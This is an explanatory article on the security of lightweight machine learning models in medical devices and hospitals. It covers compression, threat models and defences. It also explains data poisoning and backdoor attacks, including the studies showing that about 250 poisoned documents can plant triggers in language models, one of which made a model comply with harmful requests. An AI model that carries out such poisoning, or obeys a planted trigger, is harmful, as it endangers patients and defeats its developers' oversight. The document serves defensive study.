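# Security of small machine learning models on edge devices and in healthcare

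## Small models and where medicine uses them

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. A lightweight model is small and fast enough to run within the memory, power and time limits of a device or a single local computer. In medicine, these models run on hospital workstations and on edge devices, such as watches, bedside monitors, scanners and phones, which run the model where the data are collected instead of on a remote server. The security of these models concerns how someone could make them give wrong answers, copy them or extract patient data from them, and what manufacturers and hospitals can do about it.

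TinyML, at the small end of the range, is machine learning on microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside sensors and simple wearables. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical TinyML device at under one milliwatt of power and 32 to 512 kilobytes of working memory. Its flash storage, which holds both the program and the model, is often under one megabyte. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a microcontroller board with 640 kilobytes of memory to a Samsung Galaxy S24 phone with 8 gigabytes, about 12,500 times as much.

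Developers accept these limits for practical reasons. A local model answers without waiting for a network, and a battery lasts longer if the device does not stream every reading to a server. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulation often limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers, so a model that keeps data on the device is also attractive in healthcare.

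### How much medical AI is in use

The most useful public count comes from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lists the AI-based medical devices it has authorized for the American market. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports 1,614 devices on the list, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, about 76%, and cardiovascular medicine for 154. According to IntuitionLabs, a vendor that tracks the list, the count dates from the update of 4 September 2026, and the FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive. The number of lightweight models in use is unknown, because the list does not sort devices by where the model runs and counts a cloud service that analyses CT scans the same way as a classifier inside a monitor.

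Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, generally without a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices authorized by early December 2025 to a registered prospective trial, and only three had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission. ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical technology and now has an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform, reports that hospitals have no consistent way of knowing whether their AI tools work as intended after installation. This is also a security problem, because a hospital that does not know how a model normally performs will struggle to notice that someone has degraded it.

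### Three running cases

Some watches can detect signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Samsung's version is well documented because the FDA (2023) published a summary when it cleared the feature for Galaxy watches. A green light on the back of the watch measures the pulse at the wrist. Software discards recordings spoiled by movement, turns the rest into sequences of intervals between beats, and classifies each sequence as atrial fibrillation or normal rhythm. After several positive sequences, the watch notifies the wearer and suggests a 30-second electrocardiogram (ECG), which the wearer takes by touching the top button. A phone app stores the result and can produce a PDF for a doctor.

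Apple's feature works similarly. The original version tried to record one minute of heartbeats about every four hours, according to the FDA's review, *De Novo Summary (DEN180042)*. Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature* states that the feature sends a notification when five out of six sequences within 48 hours are irregular. A single bad reading, whether caused by noise or an attacker, therefore has little effect.

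The wearer acts on the watch's output but usually has no medical training and sees only a notification. In Samsung's study, with 810 analysable participants who also wore an ECG patch for about a week, the watch notified 68.0% of those who had atrial fibrillation (its sensitivity) and sent no notification to 98.8% of those who did not (its specificity). Apple reports 88.6% and 99.3% from its own study, but the participants were different people, so the figures can't be used to rank the watches. The missed cases matter more for security than the ranking does. About a third of the people with atrial fibrillation in Samsung's study received no notification from a watch that was working properly, so a missing alert is not evidence of an attack.

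Samsung's summary leaves out the size of the algorithm and whether the company trained it on examples. The running case assumes a small trained classifier of about 100,000 weights. A Galaxy watch has a full operating system and could hold a far larger model, but a cheaper wristband or chest patch may have only a microcontroller.

**An X-ray triage model on a hospital workstation.** Triage software looks for an urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung, and moves the images it flags to the top of the radiologist's reading list. One product in this area is GE's Critical Care Suite 2.0 for mobile X-ray machines. AuntMinnie's *GE Healthcare tops FDA AI device list* names it among the 42 GE devices then on the FDA list. The running example is a network with 8 million weights on an ordinary desktop computer in the radiology department, connected to the hospital's image archive.

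A radiologist still reads every image, so the direct harm from a wrong answer is delay, as when a patient with a collapsed lung waits behind twenty routine chest films. That protection may not last. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* describes authorized products moving from detection to triage and then to diagnosis, with treatment guidance as the likely next step. Attackers gain more by changing outputs that are closer to a treatment decision.

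**A small language model run offline in a clinic.** Suppose a rural clinic with a poor internet connection runs a language model with 8 billion weights offline on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. A nurse pastes in consultation notes, the model drafts a referral letter, and a doctor reads and signs it. The doctor will catch an absurd sentence but could miss a wrong dose that looks plausible, particularly at the end of a long day.

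This case has a different legal standing from the other two. Mesko found no authorized device that uses generative AI as of September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including software for administrative support and certain tools whose recommendations a professional can independently check. A letter-drafting tool could plausibly be excluded too, in which case no regulator would have examined the model before the clinic installed it.

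In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper notes that many such products are built on another company's base model and that the product's maker may know little about the training data. A clinic that downloads a free model knows even less about that data.

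### How engineers shrink a model

Quantization means storing a model's numbers at lower precision, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. In its simplest form, the engineer picks a scale *s* for a group of weights and replaces each weight *w* with an integer *q*:

q = round(w / s)

When the device runs the model, it treats the weight as if it were s × q. To use the full 8-bit range symmetrically, the engineer sets *s* to the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 127. (A common variant adds an offset, for groups whose values do not centre on zero.)

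With 8 bits, a group whose largest weight is 0.635 has a scale of 0.635 / 127 = 0.005. A weight of 0.2374 becomes 0.2374 / 0.005 = 47.48, which rounds to 47. The device computes with 47 × 0.005 = 0.235, an error of 0.0024. With 4 bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7, so the scale grows to about 0.0907. The same weight rounds to 3, which gives 0.272, an error about 14 times as large.

Rounding also discards information. At 8 bits, every weight between 0.2325 and 0.2375 becomes the same integer, 47, so many different full-precision models turn into the same compressed model. An attacker can exploit this to hide a backdoor that appears only after compression.

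The savings are large in all three cases. The weight counts are round figures for illustration, and the sizes exclude the small amount of space the scales take up.

| Case | Weights | At 32 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rhythm watch | 100,000 | 400 KB | 100 KB | 50 KB | The wearer, then perhaps a doctor |
| X-ray triage | 8 million | 32 MB | 8 MB | 4 MB | A radiologist |
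| Clinic language model | 8 billion | 32 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | A nurse or doctor |

The X-ray model would fit on its workstation at any of these precisions, so quantization mainly makes it faster. The language model does not fit on the clinic's laptop at 32 bits, and at 16 bits its weights would fill the memory and leave no room for the text. Integers are nearly a necessity on many microcontrollers because these chips often lack circuits for floating-point arithmetic, as Somvanshi and colleagues note.

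Pruning removes weights or neurons that contribute little to a model's output. An engineer might set half of the X-ray network's weights to zero and retrain it briefly to recover the lost accuracy. The file shrinks only if its format skips the zeros, or if the engineer removes whole neurons, which makes the layers smaller.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. For one chest image, the teacher might give 70% for a collapsed lung, 25% for fluid and 5% for neither. The student learns to reproduce all three numbers, which carry more information than the label "collapsed lung" alone. The student can also learn the teacher's errors this way.

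Engineers often combine these methods. Somvanshi and colleagues write that MCUNet, a family of networks whose designers fitted the architecture to the chip, can classify photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, with 480 kilobytes of memory. They describe the loss of accuracy from 8-bit quantization as minimal, but accuracy is an average, and a model's answers on particular images can change even if its accuracy stays the same.

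### From data to output, and where an attacker can act

According to Somvanshi and colleagues, machine learning practitioners first train and validate a model, often with little regard for the target hardware, and only then compress it, install it and measure it on the device. The table shows these steps for the X-ray model.

| Stage | What happens | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|---|
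| Data collection | Hospitals gather old chest images with radiologists' labels | Add or change examples (data poisoning) |
| Training | A developer fits the network on a server, or hospitals train it jointly by sending in updates and keeping the images (federated learning) | Send a harmful update, or alter the training code |
| Compression | The developer quantizes and perhaps prunes the network | Supply a model that misbehaves only once someone compresses it |
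| Model file | The developer saves the weights and the description of the layers | Edit or replace the file (model tampering) |
| Installation | The workstation downloads the file and loads it into memory | Substitute a false update, or change weights in storage or memory |
| Input | The archive sends an image to the model | Change the image slightly so that the model misreads it (an adversarial example) |
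| Output | A flag moves the image up the reading list | Suppress the flag, collect answers to build a copy (model extraction), or work out whose images were in the training data (membership inference) |

The watch follows the same route, except that the input comes from a sensor on the wearer's wrist and the model file arrives with a software update. The clinic differs more because it takes no part in producing the model file, and the person who compressed the model may be a volunteer on a public website who has no connection to the company that trained it.

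Compression also creates a gap in testing. If the developer validates the 32-bit network but ships the 8-bit one, the tests cover a model with different weights from the one the hospital uses. Retesting the compressed model on the device closes most of this gap.

### Terms for describing an attack

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. Huckelberry and colleagues assume an attacker who can access a device physically or remotely, send any traffic on its network and carry out complex physical attacks. A weaker attacker in the X-ray case would be a contractor who wants to disrupt the department and has a login to the workstation, but knows nothing about how the neural network works inside.

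Assumptions about an attacker's access affect how severe an attack appears. Huckelberry and colleagues rate each attack with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry severity scale that runs to 10. They give backdoors 4.2, assuming that the attacker needs physical access to the device, but an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data without going near the device. Changing only that assumption, from physical to network access, raises the score to 5.9 under the standard formula.

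A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. For example, a grocer's model might label photographs of apples, pears and bananas correctly, but label any fruit with a small blue sticker "banana". The sticker is the trigger. If the grocer tests the model on a thousand photographs of fruit without stickers, he might find 97% of the labels correct and have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

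The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended:

attack success rate = attacked inputs with the intended result / all attacked inputs

If the attacker puts stickers on 200 apples and the model labels 190 of them "banana", the attack success rate is 95%. A careful experimenter excludes real bananas, because the model would label them "banana" anyway. The experimenter also runs a clean model on the same stickered apples to see how often it makes the same mistake.

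The clean model's share will be close to zero for fruit but can be large in medicine. Suppose an attacker wants Samsung's watch not to alert people with atrial fibrillation. In the company's study, the unmodified feature already gave no alert to 32% of them, so a reported success rate of 40% would mean the attack added only about eight percentage points.

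## Why a small model on a device is a separate security problem

Poisoned data, backdoors and adversarial examples also threaten large models in data centres, so it isn't obvious that small models on devices need separate treatment. The argument that they do has five premises:

1. An attacker can physically reach the device.
2. The device lacks the memory and power for standard defences.
3. The compressed model on the device is not the model the developer tested.
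4. The device stays in use for years, and patches arrive slowly or never.
5. Clinical staff can tolerate little security friction, and a wrong answer can harm a patient before anyone notices.

Each premise, where it is true, means that the model lacks a protection it would have on a well-run server. A server's operator can lock the room, use extra computing power for checks, test the exact model in use and replace it within hours.

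### Physical access

When a customer queries a model in the cloud, the weights stay with the provider. When the model runs on a device, the weights are stored on the device itself. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that an attacker with physical access, or privileged access to the device's software, can copy the whole model from storage.

Extracting a device's memory can be easy. Many devices still have the electrical connections that engineers used to program and debug them. Huckelberry and colleagues cite researchers who used such connections, or read the storage chip directly, to extract the memory of three Amazon products and of devices from Google, LG, Samsung and Asus. Many chips have settings that block this, but the manufacturer has to turn them on.

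An attacker can study the model without having the victim's watch. Anyone can buy a watch and take it apart, and watches with the same software normally contain the same weights. Changing a model by hand is far less efficient, because opening one watch affects only its wearer.

However, running a model locally removes other targets. If a watch never sends its pulse recordings to a server, nobody can steal a million people's recordings from that server or intercept them on the way. Tsiatsikas and colleagues accept that local processing reduces exposure to network attacks. Huckelberry and colleagues see very little opportunity to attack microcontrollers remotely, since these devices have no reason to run services that outsiders can connect to. The most likely remote routes of attack are the device's communications and its update mechanism.

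The objection is largely right about patient data, because a thief who steals one watch gets only one person's readings. But it doesn't address the security of the model, which has moved from a guarded server to many watches. It also depends on the device itself being trustworthy. Davy Preuveneers, an innovation manager at the Belgian university KU Leuven, worked on a phone-based diabetes assistant in 2008. In the Help Net Security interview *If you can’t patch a medical device, change everything around it*, he says he would no longer treat the phone as a trusted personal device, because it runs dozens of other companies' apps. He would still process sensitive data on the phone where possible, but isolate that processing from everything else.

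### Memory and power

A microcontroller has little room left once it holds a model. Huckelberry and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises spoken keywords on a board with 320 KB of working memory and 1 MB of storage. The network takes 216 KB of the memory and 687 KB of the storage, leaving roughly 100 KB of memory and 310 KB of storage for everything else, including the sensor software, networking and security.

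They went through the standard defences and judged which ones such a chip could run. The table gives their main verdicts.

| Defence | What it protects against | Verdict for microcontrollers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising power use and radio emissions (hiding and masking) | Working out weights or keys from physical measurements | Probably infeasible | In the worst case, masking takes over 7 times the computing cycles and 11 times the memory |
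| Making the network's activation functions take constant time | The same measurements | Probably infeasible | Multiplications take twice as long |
| Memory encryption, or a trusted execution environment (a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system) | Copying memory | Probably infeasible | High computing cost, and the smallest Arm chips lack the isolated area |
| Duplicate circuits or repeated calculations | Errors an attacker causes with voltage changes or lasers | Doubtful | Extra chip area, time and power |
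| Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects web traffic | Eavesdropping and altered messages | Doubtful | Memory and storage |
| A second neural network that cleans inputs (Pixel Defend) | Adversarial examples | Infeasible | No room for a second network |
| Looking for triggers in each input | Backdoors | Doubtful | Extra work on every input |
| Monitoring queries for suspicious patterns | Model extraction | Doubtful | Extra work on every query |
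| Secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature at start-up | Replaced firmware | Workable | Common on ordinary chips |
| Read and write protection | Copying or overwriting memory | Workable, with gaps | Built into many chips, but coverage varies |
| Compact encryption and key exchange (AES and ECDH) | Eavesdropping | Workable | About 1 KB of code each |
| Signed updates | False updates | Workable | About 55 KB, including the networking software |
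| Training on adversarial examples | Adversarial examples | Workable | The cost falls before release |
| Pruning suspicious neurons | Backdoors | Workable | The cost falls before release |

Most of the workable defences are built into the chip or finished before the device ships. Most of the others run alongside the model and take up memory and power it needs. A manufacturer therefore has to choose most of the protection during design, and a hospital can add little later.

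Huckelberry and colleagues estimated feasibility from code sizes, so their verdicts are approximate, and they ask other researchers to measure running devices. For TLS, they cite a compact version that takes 45 to 300 KB of storage, depending on its features, plus about 40 KB for the networking software underneath. With every feature, the total is 340 KB, more than the example board has left. A minimal version needs 85 KB and would fit in storage, although it would still compete with the model for working memory. In their summary, they rule out TLS on these devices, which is a stronger claim than the figures support.

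Even the workable defences can offer little protection on the cheapest chips. On some of the smallest Arm microcontrollers, write protection covers at most 4 KB of storage. The heart-rhythm classifier takes up 100 KB when stored at 8-bit precision, so an attacker could overwrite at least 96% of it.

The premise about memory and power is true of a cheap chest patch but mostly false of a recent phone, provided the app's developer uses the protection that the phone offers. Huckelberry and colleagues acknowledge that phones can use security strategies similar to those of laptops and servers, and a watch with a full operating system is closer to a phone than to a microcontroller. The isolated area on a phone's processor is useful but often too small for a whole neural network. Of the 44 defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, 15 divide up the model, often so that only the sensitive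 parts run inside the isolated area. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also note that researchers have repeatedly found ways round such isolation.

### The tested model and the shipped model

If a developer tests only the 32-bit network but ships an 8-bit version, an attacker can hide a backdoor that works only in the 8-bit version.

A narrow model is easy to retest. The rhythm classifier gives one of two answers, so its maker can run the same recordings through the 32-bit model and through the watch. If the two disagree on 60 of 20,000 recordings, an engineer can look at all 60. The clinic's language model can't be checked this way, because thousands of different letters could be acceptable for the same notes.

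Retesting catches accidental damage from compression, but it would miss a backdoor unless one of the test recordings happened to contain the trigger. Compression can change how a model behaves, which is a good reason to test the version that ships, but it doesn't necessarily make the model less secure. Huckelberry and colleagues describe experiments by Costa and Pinto in which 8-bit models generally resisted four adversarial attacks better than the 16-bit and 32-bit versions did.

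### Long lives and slow patches

The American health research agency ARPA-H funds work on automatic patching for hospitals through its *UPGRADE* programme. According to the programme's description, proactive vendors patch consumer products in days or weeks, while health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale. Hospitals have many connected devices and few IT staff, and they can't easily take equipment out of service to test and install a fix. ARPA-H says devices that the manufacturer no longer supports stay exposed for far longer than a year.

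Unsupported medical devices are common. Sher Baig, the head of the security company Cyber Salus, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* that hospital equipment has a working life of 15 to 20 years. TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive* reports a vendor's survey of device buyers in which 44% said they ran unsupported devices with known, unpatched flaws.

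Finding software flaws has become cheap. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude models with existing security tools to search ten pieces of networking software used in medical devices, industrial equipment and other products. They confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them new. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the checking about 80, compared with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in an earlier project. Using the models cost between $1,200 and $2,300.

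The costs leave out the work of building the system, and the system rediscovered only 33 of the 82 known flaws that the researchers used for comparison. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works. One product in the experiment was a discontinued wireless access point whose maker had shut down, so no supplier could issue a fix. All these flaws are in ordinary software rather than machine learning models, but a flaw in a device's networking code could give an attacker the access needed to replace its model.

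AI could also dramatically shorten the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it, according to a May 2026 paper by Quest Diagnostics and a health-sector group that shares security information. *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises the paper. If an attack takes days to develop and the patch takes a year to install, the hospital is exposed for most of that year.

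The FDA states in a fact sheet that manufacturers can always update a medical device for cybersecurity, and that it does not typically need to review changes made solely for that purpose. People often blame regulation for delays in patching, and Preuveneers' interviewer assumed that many devices can't be patched without recertification, but in the United States this is generally wrong. The manufacturer must still validate the change, and the hospital must still install it.

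A manufacturer might struggle to present a retrained model as a change made solely for cybersecurity, because new weights can change how many patients the device misses. A repaired network driver may be easier to present that way.

New devices should be easier to maintain. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the FDA revised its cybersecurity guidance in February 2026, with recommendations on the design, labelling and documentation of connected devices submitted for authorization. According to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*, the agency has committed up to $43 million to ten teams and wants hospitals to secure vulnerable equipment in days instead of months. One team is building digital copies of a hospital's devices so that staff can see what a patch would disrupt before they install it. Neither effort will quickly replace older equipment, such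 as a ten-year-old scanner.

For equipment that nobody can patch, Preuveneers recommends adding protections around the device. A hospital can put it in its own network zone, allow only the connections it needs, record every remote session by the vendor and block the USB ports. Old medical devices also tend to communicate with the same few machines over known protocols, so a monitoring system can learn each device's normal traffic and alert a person when it changes. These measures make the model harder to reach, but they don't protect against a backdoor that was already in the model when the hospital bought it.

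### Security friction and unnoticed errors

Preuveneers told Help Net Security that banks add steps to protect their customers, such as a waiting period before a transfer limit can rise, while hospitals relax some controls because a delay may affect care. Ward workstations stay logged in for an entire shift, and "break-glass" access lets a clinician open a record first, with an audit afterwards. Staff also work around controls that get in their way.

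An unlocked workstation makes the X-ray model much easier to attack, because a contractor who wants to disrupt the department doesn't need a login. Locking the screen after one minute would hinder him, but it would also delay a radiographer with an urgent film.

Errors can then go unnoticed, for example when a watch fails to send an alert. Preuveneers points out that a statement invented by a language model can read like a plausible clinical sentence, enter the record and be copied into later notes.

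A narrow model has fewer ways to do harm than a language model. The watch can only send or withhold a notification, and the triage software can only change the order of a reading list. A language model can write any sentence, and it can do more damage if it has permission to draft orders or send messages. This is a good reason to give a model a narrow task and few permissions. But when the same model runs on a million watches, the total harm can be much larger than the harm from a single wrong notification would suggest.

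The risk from unlocked workstations has more to do with hospitals than with small models, since a cloud triage service opened on the same workstation has much the same weakness. But a local model's file is stored on the workstation, so an intruder with sufficient permissions could replace it. The intruder could not replace a cloud model's weights from there.

### Poisoning affects cloud models too

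If an attacker adds mislabelled chest images to a public dataset, two companies that train models on it, one for a cloud service and one for hospital workstations, could end up with the same backdoor. None of the five premises makes the workstation model's training data less safe than the cloud model's.

If a cloud provider finds a backdoor in its model, it can replace that one model, and all its customers get the clean version. A device maker with 400 hospital customers would have to persuade 400 radiology departments to install a new file. The cloud provider may also have logs it can search for the trigger, while the device maker may have no record of the images its software received. However, an attacker who alters the cloud provider's model affects every customer at once.

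Developers can use many of the same defences against poisoned data wherever the model will run. But they need a separate recovery plan for devices, including a way to find every affected copy of the model and replace it securely.

### How the premises apply to the three cases

| Premise | Heart-rhythm watch | X-ray triage workstation | Clinic language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Yes: anyone can buy one | Partly: staff, contractors and intruders | Yes: a thief can carry off the laptop |
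| Too little memory and power | No for a watch with a full operating system, yes for a microcontroller patch | No | No for ordinary security software |
| Shipped model not tested | Possible, but easy to correct | Possible, but the maker can retest | Likely: the clinic doesn't know what the person who compressed it tested |
| Slow patching | Usually no, while the maker supports it | Yes | Yes for the model, unless someone at the clinic looks for a new version |
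| Little friction, late discovery | Partly: no hospital workflow, but the wearer can't recognise a missed alert | Yes | Yes: a doctor may sign a plausible error |

No case clearly satisfies all five premises, and the differences affect which defences are worth buying. The X-ray workstation has ample power for encryption and monitoring, so its owner would gain more from faster updates and better control over who can use the machine. The choice of chip matters most for the microcontroller patch, because the hospital can't add secure boot or memory protection after buying it. Anyone can download the clinic's model, so an attacker doesn't need to steal it. The clinic mainly has to verify that the file is what its publisher claims.

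### Attacks studied and defences offered

Research does not match these needs well. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works published between 2019 and 2025 on models running on devices. Ten appear to be earlier surveys, and the other 61 are primary studies, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences.

| What the attacker does | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes inputs to cause errors | 6 | 0 |
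| Steals the model | 4 | 27 |
| Exploits the hardware, for example through timing measurements | 2 | 3 |
| Extracts private data | 2 | 10 |
| Tampers with the model or its software | 2 | 3 |
| Exhausts the device's battery or computing power | 1 | 0 |

The defence counts add up to 43, one short of the total of 44. The abstract says half of the defences address theft of intellectual property, and the conclusion says around two thirds, but the count is 27 out of 44, or 61%.

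Model theft mainly harms the manufacturer, while tampering and altered inputs can directly give a patient the wrong result. The imbalance therefore suggests that researchers have done more to protect companies' investments than to protect the people who rely on the outputs. Preventing theft also gives those people some protection, because an attacker can use a stolen copy to design adversarial examples.

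The count of zero defences against altered inputs may partly reflect how Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched. They looked for attack papers with words such as "adversarial" and "backdoor", but their search for defences combined general words such as "defence" with terms such as "trusted execution", "obfuscation" and "differential privacy", and included none for adversarial training or robustness. Costa and Pinto, whose work Huckelberry and colleagues discuss, tested six relevant defences on quantized models. Developers can also apply adversarial training to any model before release, so papers on it may never mention devices.

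Security research on the smallest devices is even scarcer. Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications on TinyML models, hardware and software from 2015 to 2023, but only nine on TinyML security. Two of the 44 defence papers in the later review concern TinyML. Both date from 2025 and deal with tampering.

The attack results are also hard to apply to medicine. About half of the 17 attack papers tested phone apps, and none of the listed targets is a medical device. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report high effectiveness across the field, but their percentages measure different things, including the share of apps with a weakness, the accuracy of guesses about training data and extra battery drain. None of these percentages estimates how often an attack on a hospital's X-ray software would succeed.

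## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data to make the trained model misbehave as the attacker wishes. For example, a technician might send a developer 300 chest films of collapsed lungs labeled "no collapsed lung". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a review of attacks on models that read signals such as heartbeats and brain waves, distinguishes adding new examples from changing the features or labels of existing ones. Either way, the attacker acts before the developer has finished the model and never needs to touch the device.

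Training data also contain unintentional faults. A tired radiologist mislabels a film, or a dataset with few young women produces a biased model that works less well for them. Drift happens later, for example when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images don't resemble the ones in the training data.

Scattered labelling errors partly cancel out because they affect the model in different ways, while poisoned examples all train it towards the same wrong rule. Bias is harder to distinguish from poisoning because both can make a model fail consistently for one group of patients. An investigator who looks only at the model's errors may be unable to tell which caused them. Records of who contributed the data, and when, may be the only evidence of intent.

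### How a few examples create a backdoor

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. If an attacker has added examples with a trigger, the loss has two parts:

total loss = loss on clean examples with correct labels + loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chest films. An attacker takes 500 that show a collapsed lung, adds a small white square to one corner of each and changes the label to "no collapsed lung". During training, the model may correctly answer "collapsed lung" for one of these films, but the false label makes this count as a mistake. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, which it can do by treating the square as evidence against a collapsed lung. After enough marked films have shifted the weights this way, the model answers "no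 collapsed lung" when it sees the square, whatever else the image shows.

None of the other 19,500 films has a square, so the model can learn the false rule without giving a worse answer on any of them. The developer's test films have no squares either, so test accuracy stays high.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *BadNets* (2017). Their network had four layers and, going by the layer sizes, about 281,000 weights, less than three times as many as the heart-rhythm classifier. The trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of the image. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of the triggered images. In a variant of the attack that changed every digit to the next one, the network's first layer developed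 filters that responded to the trigger.

They then trained a larger network to recognise traffic signs, with triggers the size of a Post-it note. It classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the trigger. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% with one. The attack also worked on a photograph they took of a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it.

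These attackers controlled the whole training process, and Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings to make the backdoor work in some of the digit attacks. A hospital technician can't control training in this way, but *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reports success rates above 90% from adding a small number of poisoned samples to the training set.

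A backdoor is a targeted attack, because the attacker chooses both the inputs and the wrong answer. Targeted attacks don't have to use a trigger. For instance, an attacker could mislabel only the X-rays that show a very small lung collapse, so that the model misses those cases in ordinary use. An untargeted attack makes the model worse overall, which is easier to notice because accuracy on a clean test set falls.

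In a clean-label attack, every label stays correct, so a radiologist who rechecks the labels will find nothing wrong with them. The attacker adds a faint pattern to X-rays of healthy lungs and leaves the label "no collapsed lung" unchanged. The network learns to associate the pattern with healthy lungs, and the attacker later adds it to an X-ray of a collapsed lung to make the network classify it as healthy. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes such an attack on image networks.

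### Number of poisoned samples or share of the data

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, challenged this view. Its attack on the largest model tested needed 250 poisoned documents. An earlier attack had assumed control of 0.1% of the training text, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

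The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data for each of these eight set-ups and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

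Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers compared each model's responses to 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50.

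The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They first continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success rate depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. They also fine-tuned Meta's free Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the success rate.

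The fine-tuning result is the most relevant to small models. In the main experiment, larger models were trained on more clean data. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden some of the dilution of the poison. In the fine-tuning experiment, the model stayed the same size while the clean data grew a hundredfold. That model had 8 billion weights, the same number as the clinic's model. If a clinic group fine-tuned such a model on its own letters, anyone who could add letters to the collection would have an opportunity to poison the model.

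The study covered simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish or switching language. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned samples. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In the main experiment, models received at most twice the standard amount of training for their size, but developers often train small models for much longer than that.

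### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough in medicine

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, January 2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues drew on 41 earlier studies to analyze data poisoning in hospitals. They concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of dataset size, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Their opening example is a radiology model that misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients because an insider added 250 poisoned images to a training set of one million.

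The JMIR paper reports no attacks of its own, so its conclusion depends on the studies it cites. It says that about 200 to 400 poisoned samples are enough to attack the convolutional networks common in medical imaging, whether the training set has 10,000 images or 1 million. It cites the 2019 journal version of *BadNets* for this claim, but the 2017 version doesn't support it. Gu and colleagues used handwritten digits and a set of 8,612 traffic-sign images, both far smaller than a million, and they reported the poisoned share instead of testing whether the number alone matters. Their digit attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the data. The standard digit training set has 60,000 images, so 10% is at least 6,000, more than ten times the upper end of the JMIR range.

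The row for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, cites a paper from 2018, before vision transformers existed.

The claim about images could still be true, because the mechanism is similar. Clean films without a white square don't contradict a false rule about white squares. But the strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset comes from language models with artificial triggers. To confirm this for images, someone would have to repeat the test on image networks with datasets of very different sizes.

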